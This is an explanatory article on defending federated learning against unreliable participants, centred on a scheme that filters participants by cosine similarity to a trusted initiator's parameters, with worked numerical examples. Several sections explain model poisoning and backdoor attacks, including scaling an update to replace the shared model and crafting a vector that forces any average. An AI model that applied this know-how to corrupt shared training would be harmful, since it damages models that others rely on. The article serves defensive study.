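# Filtering participants in collaborative training by similarity to a trusted initiator's model

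## Training a shared model with participants who may be unreliable

Federated learning, also called collaborative or multi-party learning, lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to a server, which averages them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, which hold useful data, such as photos and typed text, that people would rather not upload. Companies have since adopted the method for uses beyond phones. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) mention a bank that uses it to predict credit risk and a group of more than ten drug companies that uses it in drug discovery.

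The parties cannot see each other's data, so they cannot check it. A party may hold bad records or deliberately send harmful numbers. One family of defences compares what each party sends with a vector from a source that everyone trusts, and excludes whatever differs too much. In *Reliability Check via Weight Similarity in Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Edemacu, Jang and Kim, 2021), the trusted source is the initiator, the party that starts the training.

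### One round of training

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that define it, and they can be treated as one long vector. A small digit-recognition network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 199,210 parameters, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the current shared model, the global model, has parameters (10, 4). The server sends it to three participants. Each trains it further on its own data and sends back what it ends up with: participant A, with 100 training examples, returns (12, 4); B, also with 100, returns (10, 8); and C, with 200, returns (11, 5). The server then combines the three, a step called aggregation. In the standard method, federated averaging, each participant counts in proportion to its number of examples, so A and B get a quarter each and C gets a half:

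¼ × (12, 4) + ¼ × (10, 8) + ½ × (11, 5) = (11, 5.5)

The combined result is the new global model. One round consists of downloading, training, uploading and combining. Training takes many rounds, often thousands, and in large systems the server picks a different random subset of participants for each round.

An update is the difference between a participant's parameters after local training and the global parameters it started from. Here A's update is (2, 0), B's is (0, 4) and C's is (1, 1). Their weighted average is (1, 1.5), and adding that to (10, 4) gives (11, 5.5) again. For plain averaging, then, it makes no difference whether participants send parameters or updates. (For a similarity score it does.)

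Averaging works partly because all participants start each round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 examples and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Comparing participants' vectors is also reasonable only because of this common start.

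### Four kinds of participant

Even an honest participant with good data will have a vector that differs somewhat from everyone else's, because no two datasets are the same.

Honest participants may also have noisy data. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives examples such as a phone with a low-resolution camera whose pictures have been scaled up, a user who accidentally marks a recommendation as irrelevant, and a bug that inverts the pixels of every image before training. The participant may not know that anything is wrong. The survey treats such faults as mild forms of attack, generally less damaging than deliberate attacks but possibly more common.

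An honest participant can hold data that are accurate but unusual. In a consortium of general hospitals, for example, a children's hospital has different patients, so its parameters will move in a different direction during training. McMahan and colleagues took such differences, known as heterogeneous data, to be normal, since the data on one person's phone reflect that person's habits and will not represent the population. Leaving such a participant out can deprive the model of information that only that participant's data contain. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, warn that removing outliers may lower the quality of the model when honest participants' data differ, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a "long tail of users" whom a defence may misclassify as noise.

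A malicious participant tries to damage the model through what it sends, to learn other people's private data, or both. Edemacu and colleagues consider both kinds of attack.

An unreliable participant is one whose contribution would harm the model, whether through poor data or by intent. The server receives only vectors, and one that lies far from the rest might come from a broken camera, a saboteur or a children's hospital. The hospital is not unreliable in this sense, but a filter may well treat it as if it were. A harmful vector can also lie close to the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that moderate false values from a few machines are hard to detect but can still do significant damage.

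### Poisoning, backdoors and curious servers

Poisoning means corrupting a model during training. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with its own training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then trains as the rules prescribe. In model poisoning, it alters the parameters or the update directly. Data poisoning always results in an altered update, so model poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, usually with fewer participants. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tested both on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Making an attack work half the time took 8 compromised participants with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning.

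Attackers also differ in their goals. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model wrong on as many inputs as possible. A backdoor makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing on certain inputs while it stays accurate on its ordinary task, so tests on ordinary inputs won't reveal the attack. In one of the examples from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The attacker multiplies its update by a factor large enough that, even after averaging, it replaces the global model with the attacker's own. In their experiments, one attacker taking part in one round could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

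The server may also be a privacy risk. An honest-but-curious server carries out every step correctly but tries to learn from whatever it receives, and updates can leak information about the data used to compute them. Edemacu and colleagues assume a server of this kind, so they have participants encrypt what they upload. They also assume that the server does not collude with any participant.

### What one extreme vector does to an average

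Suppose five participants' updates are averaged with equal weight. Four participants are honest and send (1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The fifth wants to move the model the opposite way, so that the average of all five updates is (−2, −2). The five updates must then add up to (−10, −10). The honest ones add up to (8, 8), so the fifth participant sends (−18, −18).

A single participant can make an average come out to any value it likes. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, show that it can do so by multiplying the desired average by the number of participants, subtracting the sum of what the others send, and sending the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a server is equally vulnerable if it forms any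 weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero. The attacker does need to know, or guess, what the others are sending. With many participants, the vector it must send also becomes huge, so anyone who looks is likely to notice it.

"Byzantine", a word in many paper titles in this field, describes participants that may send anything, either because they malfunction or because they are malicious. The term comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals of a Byzantine army, some of whom are traitors.

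### Rules that trust nobody in particular

Several aggregation rules resist such vectors without relying on any trusted party. They look only at how the vectors compare with one another.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the values participants sent for each parameter and keeps the middle one. In the example, the first coordinates are −18, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so their median is 2.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops a fixed number of the largest values and the same number of the smallest, then averages the rest. Yin and colleagues proved error bounds for both rules.

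Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one participant's vector and uses it whole. It scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then picks the vector with the lowest score. With n participants of whom at most f are malicious, it counts the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which is two in the example. If the score included the distances to all vectors, two attackers could defeat it by working together. One would send an enormous vector to move the group's mean away from the honest vectors, and the other would send that mean, which would get the lowest score and be selected.

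| Way of combining the five updates | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the four honest updates, for comparison | (2, 2) |
| Plain average of all five | (−2, −2) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | (1.67, 1.67) |
| Krum, allowing for one malicious participant | (2, 2) |

All three rules rely on honest participants outnumbering dishonest ones. If three of the five participants collude and each sends (−2, −2), the median is (−2, −2), and the two honest updates look like the outliers. A rule that uses only the vectors cannot distinguish a dishonest majority from an honest one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule robust if the worst-case squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the spread of the honest vectors, is bounded. With n participants, f of them malicious,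 no rule can be robust unless n is greater than 2f, and even then the bound cannot be lower than f/(n − 2f). With 20 participants, that minimum is 0.125 for two malicious ones and 4.5 for nine. Krum needs slightly more than a bare honest majority, since n must exceed 2f + 2.

The rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. When Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier across 20 honest machines, plain averaging beat every robust rule they tried, and the median and Krum lost the most accuracy. When four of the machines sent random vectors, plain averaging failed, while the robust rules merely became less accurate. Carefully designed attacks can do more damage than random vectors. Cao and colleagues found that an attack designed for Krum raised its error rate on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%, and *XFED* (2026) cites several more studies in which carefully crafted updates got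 past rules of this type.

### Distance and angle

A filter needs a number for how close two vectors are, and there are two common choices.

Krum uses Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. For u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂), it is √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)²). The distance is zero when the vectors are identical and has no upper limit.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

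cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u, or √(u₁² + u₂²). It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Both formulas extend to any number of parameters by adding more terms of the same form. Measured against (3, 4), which has length 5, some other vectors come out as follows.

| Vector | Euclidean distance from (3, 4) | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) |
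|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1 |
| (300, 400) | 495 | 1 |
| (−4, 3) | 7.07 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 10 | −1 |

Cosine similarity ignores length. The vector (300, 400) gets a perfect score when compared with (3, 4), although it would have a hundred times the influence in a plain average of updates. Any sensible filter would still catch the attacker's (−18, −18) from the earlier example, because its cosine with the honest average (2, 2) is −1.

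### Where a trusted reference can sit

Krum compares every vector with its neighbours, any of which may be false. The alternative is to compare every vector with a reference vector that is known to be good. Only outside information of this sort can remove the need for an honest majority. According to the overview by Yang and colleagues, the median requires more than half of the participants to be honest, while a method called Zeno, whose server has an independent estimate of the right direction, requires just one.

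The server can provide the reference. In the scheme of Cao and colleagues, the organisation that runs the server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and computes an update from it in every round, as a participant would. Fewer than 100 examples were enough in their experiments. The scheme requires a trustworthy server and someone to gather data that resemble the participants' data.

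Each participant can also hold its own reference model. In some networks there is no server, and participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. Yang and colleagues describe how each participant has to screen the models it receives before mixing them into its own. The only model whose origin a participant knows is its own, so it can use that as the reference. Participants don't have to agree on whom to trust, but one with poor data will judge its neighbours against a poor reference.

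To protect privacy, Edemacu and colleagues have the initiator, rather than the server, provide the reference for judging participants. The initiator is a participant like the others, except that it sets the initial parameters and the others trust its data to be good. In an earlier scheme by Zhao and colleagues, the server scored participants on a validation dataset, which gave it a clue to what the training data looked like, and it could also read the trained model. With the initiator as the reference, the server holds no data and sees the parameters only in encrypted form.

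## How the initiator's parameters are used to accept or reject others

In the scheme of Edemacu and colleagues, encryption determines who computes what but doesn't affect which participants the server accepts, so the description below leaves it out.

The initiator wants partners because it has too little data of its own. It sends its initial parameters to the server, which makes them available as the first global model. Each round then has four steps:

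1. Everyone, including the initiator, downloads the global parameters and trains on their own data for a set number of epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the data.)
2. Everyone sends the server the parameters they end up with. The initiator's vector is W₀ and a participant's is Wₚ.
3. Each participant gets a similarity score, the cosine similarity between its vector and the initiator's: S = cos(W₀, Wₚ).
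4. The server accepts the participants for whom T < S ≤ 1, where T is the threshold, and averages their parameters with the initiator's:

new global parameters = (W₀ + W₁ + … + W_P) / (P + 1)

P is the number of participants accepted in that round. Edemacu and colleagues posted the preprint with these formulas in January 2021, and the journal *Information Sciences* published the paper later that year.

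The server sends the new global model to everyone, including the participants it has just rejected. A rejection therefore lasts only one round, and a rejected participant starts the next with the same parameters as everyone else and gets a new score. Participants can leave at any time, and the initiator stops when its own model is barely improving and the others have left.

Every model in the average has equal weight, whereas federated averaging weights models by how many examples each participant holds. With P participants accepted, the initiator's share is 1/(P + 1), which is a fifth when P is 4 and 1% when P is 99. If nobody passes, the initiator's own model becomes the global model and the collaboration has no effect in that round. A stricter threshold therefore tends to give the initiator more influence, because the initiator's parameters exclude more participants and make up more of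 the average.

### A round with two participants

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the parties send these vectors after local training:

| Party | Parameters | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | (0.8, 0.6) | not scored | always included |
| Participant A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | accepted |
| Participant B | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | rejected |

All three vectors have length 1, so each score is the sum of the products of matching parameters. The score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for A and 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 for B.

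The server averages the initiator's vector with A's and gets (0.7, 0.7). If it had also included B's, the average would have been about (0.27, 0.73). The first parameter would have dropped by more than half because B's value for it has the opposite sign.

Real parameter vectors will differ in length, and the formula averages them without rescaling them. If A had sent (6, 8) instead, its score would still have been 0.96, but the average would have been (3.4, 4.3).

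### The argument behind the score

Edemacu and colleagues intend the score as a measure of how similar a participant's *data* are to the initiator's. Their argument depends on how training works. Training reduces the loss, a number for how wrong the model is on the data. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. The argument, with its unstated steps filled in, goes like this:

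- Parties with similar data compute similar gradients.
- Parties that start from the same parameters and follow similar gradients end up with similar parameters.
- So if a participant's parameters are unlike the initiator's, its data are unlike the initiator's too. Since the initiator's data are good, the participant's are poor.
- If its parameters are like the initiator's, its data are good.

They illustrate it with a model with one parameter, r. A number p represents one party's data, and that party's loss is (pr − 5)². The other party has q in place of p. The gradients are 2p(pr − 5) and 2q(qr − 5), and a training step replaces r with r − γ × gradient, where γ is a small number called the learning rate. If p and q are close, so are the gradients and the new values of r. For example, with r = 1, p = 2 and q = 2.1, the gradients are −12 and −12.18. With γ = 0.05, r becomes 1.6 for the first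 party and 1.609 for the second.

This reasoning is about how data affects parameters, but filtering requires judging data from parameters. If similar data always produced similar parameters, dissimilar parameters would prove that the data was dissimilar, but similar parameters would not prove that the data was similar, because different data might produce the same parameters. Data can also differ from the initiator's without being poor.

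Edemacu and colleagues claim only a "high likelihood" that similar data give similar gradients, but a filter can be useful even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose four participants are reliable and two are unreliable, and the filter accepts a reliable one 90% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time. On average, it accepts 3.6 reliable and 0.4 unreliable participants, so the unreliable share drops from a third to a tenth. The filter's usefulness therefore depends on how often each step of the argument fails, and for which participants.

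### From similar data to similar gradients

In the one-parameter example this step is safe, since a small change in p makes only a small change in the gradient. In practice, though, "similar data" means different examples from the same kind of source, such as different patients at two hospitals that may see the same mix of patients. A gradient computed from a few examples depends heavily on which examples they are.

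The evidence is mixed on whether honest participants' updates are similar. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared pairs of updates with no attacker present. Even when all participants had data from the same distribution, the cosine similarities between single gradients varied widely, and many were negative. With the same kind of data but longer local training, as in federated averaging, the updates pointed in almost the same direction, probably because many training steps average out the noise from individual batches.

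*On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) found nearly the reverse. After a small number of rounds of federated averaging, the average cosine similarity between two participants' updates was close to zero, while single gradients stayed more alike. The disagreement may come from the data, because each participant in that study's handwriting task holds one person's writing, and people write differently.

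Both studies measured updates. Edemacu and colleagues compare whole parameter vectors, which will usually look more alike because they all contain the same starting point.

### From similar gradients to similar parameters

If two parties take one step from the same starting parameters, their new parameter vectors differ by γ times the difference between their gradients. They then compute their next gradients at slightly different points, so the differences can build up.

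Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, proved a limit on how far they can build up. (This is a different Zhao from the one mentioned earlier.) They compared the averaged model with one trained centrally on everybody's data. When both start from the same parameters, the distance between them after one round is at most

γ × (weighted average over participants of Dₖ × Gₖ)

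Dₖ measures how much participant k's mix of classes differs from the overall mix, by summing the absolute differences in each class's share. If ten digits are equally common overall, a participant that has only sevens gets |1 − 0.1| = 0.9 for the sevens and 0.1 for each of the other nine digits, for a total of 1.8. Gₖ depends on the size of the gradients and grows with the number of local steps. If the parties start from different parameters, the bound has another term, which carries the initial difference forward and can amplify it.

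This supports, within limits, the inference that participants with similar data will have similar parameters. The proof leaves out random sampling variation and assumes that images of the same digit look alike across participants, so it covers differences in class proportions but not blurred images or wrong labels. It also gives only an upper limit on the distance between parameters, so participants with very different data may still have similar parameters.

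Neural networks can diverge even when they are trained on identical data. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in the same order, after making a tiny change to one copy. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough for the copies to reach different solutions, meaning that models on the straight line between them had a higher loss. Averaging the weights of two such copies can therefore produce a worse model. When they made the same small changes 0.5% of the way through training, the effect was much weaker.

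Their copies trained to the end without being averaged. In the initiator scheme, everyone returns to a common model each round, so there is less time to drift apart, but scores are still likely to be least informative in the first rounds. The problem also depends on the model. Logistic regression, one of the two model types Edemacu and colleagues tested, has a loss with a single valley, so training runs can't settle in different ones. Kwok and colleagues found that networks already trained on another task were far more stable than randomly initialised ones, though longer pre-training made some language models less stable. An initiator that starts from a pre-trained model may therefore get more meaningful scores.

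### Good data, dissimilar parameters

A participant with accurate data can still get a low score if its data cover something the initiator's data do not. Suppose a medical model has one parameter for adults and one for children. The right value for both is 1, and training starts from (0.1, 0.1). The initiator is a hospital that treats only adults, so it trains the model to (1, 0.1). A children's hospital trains it to (0.1, 1). Each model has the right value for its own hospital's patients, but the cosine similarity between the two is 0.20.

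With a threshold of 0.5, the server rejects the children's hospital and the global model becomes (1, 0.1). In the next round, the hospital starts from this model and reaches (1, 1), while the initiator stays at (1, 0.1). The score is now 0.77, so the server accepts the hospital, one round late. With a threshold of 0.8, the server would reject the hospital in that round and every later one, because nothing would change between rounds, and the parameter for children would stay at 0.1.

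Zhao and colleagues observed the same kind of divergence in real networks. They divided handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken keywords among ten participants, without adding noise or wrong labels. The participants' class mixes ranged from identical to a single class each. After one round, the averaged parameters were further from those of central training when the mixes were more uneven.

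A low cosine alone does not show whether a participant should be left out or put in a different group. Edemacu and colleagues leave the participant out, but *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) uses the cosine between participants' updates to detect that their data distributions differ, and puts participants with a low cosine in different groups.

The amount of local training also affects who is accepted. Suppose two parties have identical data, start with parameters (1, 0), and would both reach (0, 1) if they trained for long enough. Each epoch moves their parameters a fifth of the remaining distance. The initiator trains for one epoch and sends (0.8, 0.2). The participant trains for ten and sends about (0.11, 0.89). Their cosine similarity is 0.36, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes the participant, even though its model is much closer to (0, 1) than the initiator's.

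Edemacu and colleagues did not test this case, since all the parties in their experiments ran the same code. Setting the same number of epochs for everyone does not entirely prevent it, because with batches of 100 examples, an epoch is 100 steps for a participant with 10,000 examples and 500 steps for one with 50,000.

### Different data, similar parameters

The one-parameter example also shows that similar parameters do not always mean similar data. At r = 1, the gradient is 2 × 2 × (2 − 5) = −12 for p = 2 and 2 × 3 × (3 − 5) = −12 for p = 3. After one step the two parties have the same parameter, although their data differ and would eventually lead them to r = 2.5 and r = 1.67.

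This is not rare, because at r = 1 any two values of p that add up to 5 give the same gradient. For example, p = 0 and p = 5 both give a gradient of zero, so the parameter doesn't move. The data are useless at p = 0, where the loss is 25 whatever r is, while at p = 5 the model already fits the data perfectly.

More training can separate such pairs. With γ = 0.05, the parties with p = 2 and p = 3 both move to 1.6 in the first step, but after the second they are at 1.96 and 1.66. The example of Edemacu and colleagues is about closeness, but their score measures angle. It would not detect even that difference, because the cosine between any two positive single numbers is 1.

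The more parameters a model has, the more entries its gradient has, and the harder it is to find different data that produce exactly the same gradient. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) studies such matches because a company might use them to lie about which data it trained on. It proves that two different labelled examples never give the same gradient in a standard fully connected network. For batches, only the average gradient has to match, so if the batch is large enough relative to the network's first layer, infinitely many altered batches give the same gradient as the original. The paper constructs one such altered batch for 32 handwritten digits and a network with eight hidden units.

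The altered images may contain pixel values that no real image could have. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid images that match exactly, and they suspect that none exists. If they are right, that would reassure an auditor who recomputes each step and tolerates only rounding errors. But a similarity filter allows much larger differences. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts any vector within 60 degrees of the initiator's.

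A participant may not even need data to score well. In the example with different amounts of training, everyone starts the round at (1, 0) and the initiator moves to (0.8, 0.2). A participant that does no training and sends back (1, 0) gets a score of 0.97.

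## Comparing parameters, comparing updates and testing performance

When a filter compares whole parameter vectors, the similarity score can mostly reflect the models' shared starting point. Some filters compare only the updates. Others measure how well each participant's model performs on test data.

### How the starting point hides recent change

Suppose the global parameters are (10, 0). During the round, the initiator's update is (0, 0.5) and a participant's is (0, −0.5), so they send (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is

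(10 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (10² + 0.5²) = 99.75 / 100.25 = 0.995

The cosine of the two updates is −1. A threshold of 0.99 on the cosine of the parameters would still let the participant in, and the average would be (10, 0), so the round would achieve nothing.

If the start is w and the updates are u and v, the dot product of the two parameter vectors is |w|² + w·(u + v) + u·v. Only the last term depends on whether the updates agree with each other, and when the start is much longer than the updates, the first term swamps it. For two opposite updates of equal length, both at right angles to the start, the cosine of the parameters is

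(1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

where r is the length of an update divided by the length of the start. This gives 0.995 for r = 0.05, 0.6 for r = 0.5 and 0 for r = 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would reject the participant only if each party had moved by more than 58% of the start's length.

Comparing parameters therefore works when the initial parameters are small or the updates are large. If training starts from all zeros, as it can in logistic regression, parameters and updates are identical in the first round. Long local training also helps because it tends to produce larger updates. In their logistic regression experiment on handwritten digits, Edemacu and colleagues had each party train for five epochs per round, which is about 390 steps for a party with 10,000 examples.

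After long training, comparing parameters can work better than comparing updates. Suppose two parties start from (10, 0), a poor model for both, and end at (2, 5) and (2, −5). Their updates, (−8, 5) and (−8, −5), have a cosine of 0.44 because both moved away from the same bad start. The cosine of their parameters is −0.72, which better reflects how different the two models are.

Parameter scores are likely to become less informative as training goes on, because the global model moves away from zero and the updates shrink. Every participant's score then rises, including the scores of those with poor data. Starting from a pre-trained model has the same drawback. It may keep participants' models from drifting apart by chance, but if local training changes the parameters only slightly, almost any participant will score close to 1.

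Comparing updates avoids this. Cao and colleagues compare updates and count negative cosine similarities as zero, a rule that *RFLPA* (2024) adopts. The initiator scheme could also compare updates, since every party knows the global parameters it started from and can subtract them.

### Direction, distance and length

With Euclidean distance the problem doesn't arise. The start cancels when one parameter vector is subtracted from another, so the distance between parameters equals the distance between updates. It is 1 in the first example. Distance has other weaknesses, as some updates compared with a reference update of (3, 4) show:

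| Update | Cosine with (3, 4) | Distance from (3, 4) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.3, −0.4) | −1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 4.47 | 5 |
| (−5, 0) | −0.6 | 8.94 | 5 |

The first three updates have nearly the same distance, although one points the wrong way. Cosine similarity gives (−0.3, −0.4) the worst possible score, although that update would do less harm than (−5, 0). Length alone can't distinguish (5, 0) from (−5, 0), but it can identify very large vectors.

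Some defences filter by distance. Zhao and Wan (2023) describe a simple one in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. The server computes a gradient from a small clean dataset and discards any participant's gradient that is too far from it. A filter can also combine two measures, using cosine similarity to decide which updates to accept and then rescaling the accepted updates to a common length.

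### Single layers and samples of parameters

A single similarity score over all of a neural network's parameters can hide a disagreement in a small layer. Suppose the initiator's update is (6, 8) in the first layer and 1 in the second, and a participant's is (6, 8) in the first and −1 in the second. The cosine similarity over all three numbers is 99/101, or about 0.98, but it is 1 for the first layer alone and −1 for the second.

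The last layer seems to be the most sensitive to which classes a participant holds. Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, trained ten copies of a four-layer network separately on handwritten digits, with a different mix of digits for each copy. After 1,000 steps, the copies were most alike in the layers nearest the input and least alike in the last layer. A filter that looks only at the last layer needs less computation, but *Celtibero* (2024), which aggregates layer by layer, warns that such a filter may miss poisoning elsewhere in the network.

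Another shortcut is to compare a random sample of parameters. If no small group of parameters dominates the cosine similarity, a sample of 100 typically estimates it to within about 0.1, and a sample of 10,000 to within about 0.01, regardless of model size. This is accurate enough to detect differences spread across the whole model, but less reliable for differences concentrated in a few parameters. If an attacker alters 1% of the parameters, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

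### The last global model as the reference

A server without trusted data can use the latest global model as its reference. In CosDefense, the filter that Yaldiz and colleagues propose, participant i's score is

cos(θ, gᵢ)

where θ is the last layer of the global model at the start of the round and gᵢ is the participant's update to that layer. The server needs nothing beyond what it already receives, but it must see each participant's update unencrypted.

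Here a *high* score is suspicious, and the server excludes participants who score far above the others. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that honest updates become smaller as training converges, which should lower their scores, but this doesn't follow because cosine ignores length. Their measurements are better evidence. The server sampled ten of the 100 participants each round, and from round 200 on, 30% of participants sent updates designed to push the model away from the honest direction. The average score rose sharply when the attack began.

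The explanation may be that reversing an update reverses the sign of its cosine with any fixed vector, so if honest updates score slightly below zero, reversed ones will score slightly above. In that case, the method should work against attacks that reverse the honest direction, but there is no reason to expect it to work against other attacks.

Against this attack, CosDefense stayed accurate on handwritten digits with up to 40% of participants malicious, the highest share tested. The accuracy of Krum and a version of the median collapsed once 30% were malicious.

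CosDefense did badly against five other attacks. Yan, Wang and colleagues tested it in *FedRoLA* on five datasets with 128 participants, 32 of them controlled by an attacker. When the attacker knew the honest updates, CosDefense flagged 37% to 89% of honest participants and 27% to 89% of malicious ones, depending on the attack and the dataset. Cao and colleagues' filter, which uses trusted data, wrongly flagged 12% to 35% of honest participants in the same tests. Yan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but CosDefense's error rates are too high for a moderate bias to change the conclusion.

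Their own method, FedRoLA, also treats high scores as suspicious but scores each layer separately. In one version, a layer's score is the cosine between the participant's update to that layer and the global model's parameters for it, according to the formula in *FedGraM* (2025). The other version compares participants with one another. For each layer, the server starts with a cut-off of 0.9 and lowers it in steps of 0.1 until it flags at least one participant, ignoring any result that flags half the participants or more. It then looks for participants flagged in every layer, and if there are none, it lowers the number of layers required. Flagged participants lose influence gradually.

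The version that compares participants with one another wrongly flagged 2% to 6% of honest participants and caught 84% to 98% of malicious ones, but it relies on most participants being honest. When Yan and colleagues treated the whole model as one layer, accuracy fell by only about four percentage points at most, and in some tests it rose slightly.

If harmful updates have already changed the global model, the server in both methods judges the next round against a damaged reference, a problem that a trusted reference avoids.

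### Testing each model on held-out data

The server can also measure the accuracy of each participant's model on data that no participant trained on. *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Deep Learning with Unreliable Participants* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) does this in a scheme called SecProbe, which Edemacu and colleagues set out to improve on.

The SecProbe server holds a small labelled validation set, which could come from a public dataset or from former participants who no longer mind sharing. In each round, it waits until M participants have sent their parameters and gives each one a utility score, u. For a classifier, u is the share of validation examples the model gets right. For a model that predicts numbers, it is the average over the examples of

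1 − |z − y| / y

where y is the true value and z is the prediction, capped at 3y. If the true value is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.6, the example contributes 0.8.

The server doesn't simply take the best models. If it did, a participant could compare its own parameters with the new global ones and work out whose data were poor, which Zhao and colleagues regard as private information. So it draws K participants at random, without replacement, and averages their parameters with equal weight. At each draw, the chance of picking a participant is proportional to

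exp(ε × u / (2 × K × Δ))

Here ε sets the privacy level, with smaller values giving more privacy, and Δ is the most that one validation example can change a score. Zhao and colleagues set Δ to ½ for classifiers.

This privacy can remove most of the filter's power. With K = 4 and ε = 1, a participant whose model is right 90% of the time is only about 11% more likely to be drawn first than one whose model is right 50% of the time. This calculation uses Δ = ½, the worst case, which applies to a validation set with a single example. In a fixed set of 100 examples, changing one alters the accuracy by at most 0.01, and with Δ = 0.01 the better participant would be about 148 times as likely to be drawn first. The privacy guarantee covers only one round and weakens with each additional round.

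Participants protect their training data separately, by adding noise to the loss function before they train, so the server receives noisy parameters.

*FedMID* (2024) lets a server study how models behave without real data, by feeding them random synthetic inputs and using the values their inner layers produce. This falls between comparing parameters and testing performance, because the server examines what the network computes but not whether its answers are right.

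### How far an update lowers the loss

SecProbe scores a finished model. Zeno scores the step a participant proposes, by estimating how much it would lower the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, define the score of a gradient g as

score = f(x) − f(x − γg) − ρ|g|²

where x is the current global model, f is the loss on a few examples held by the server, γ is the learning rate and ρ is a small constant that penalises long vectors. The server ranks the participants, drops the b lowest and averages the rest.

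The one-parameter model from earlier, with loss (pr − 5)², shows how the score works. Let the server's data have p = 2, and let r = 1 and γ = 0.05. The loss is 9. An honest gradient of −12 moves r to 1.6 and lowers the loss to 3.24, so with ρ = 0.0005 the score is 5.76 − 0.07 = 5.69. The reversed gradient, +12, moves r to 0.4, raises the loss to 17.64 and scores −8.71. A gradient of zero leaves the loss unchanged and scores 0.

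The number dropped, b, must be at least the number of faulty participants, so the server needs an upper limit on how many are faulty. It must also see individual gradients and have examples that represent the overall data. It draws these examples after the gradients arrive, so that an attacker can't tailor a gradient to them.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on small colour photographs with 20 participants and four server examples per round. When 12 participants trained on wrong labels or sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule that converged in every experiment. The test needed little computation, since scoring 20 proposed models and the current one on four examples takes 84 evaluations, fewer than the 100 examples in a single participant's batch.

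A later version, Zeno++, handles gradients one at a time as they arrive. With nothing to rank, it needs a fixed threshold. To save computation, it also replaces the measured drop in the loss with an estimate from the slope. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, compute a gradient v from the server's validation data, rescale each participant's gradient g to the same length as v, and accept it if

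γ(v·g) − ρ|g|² ≥ −γε

where ε is a tolerance, unrelated to the ε in SecProbe. Because g and v now have equal length, v·g is |v|² times their cosine. Dividing by γ|v|² turns the rule into

cos(v, g) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/|v|²

So for very small steps, testing performance is equivalent to comparing directions. Zeno++ is a cosine filter with a threshold that depends on the length of v. With the experiments' settings (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1), the threshold is about 0.02 when v is long and −0.08 when its length is 1. If the length falls below about 0.31, the threshold is less than −1 and the server accepts every gradient, after first shrinking it to the length of v.

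When eight of ten participants sent reversed gradients at ten times the normal length, ordinary training failed but Zeno++ still made reasonable progress. Its filtering also rejected about half of all honest gradients, which fits the finding that single gradients from honest participants often have negative cosine similarity with one another.

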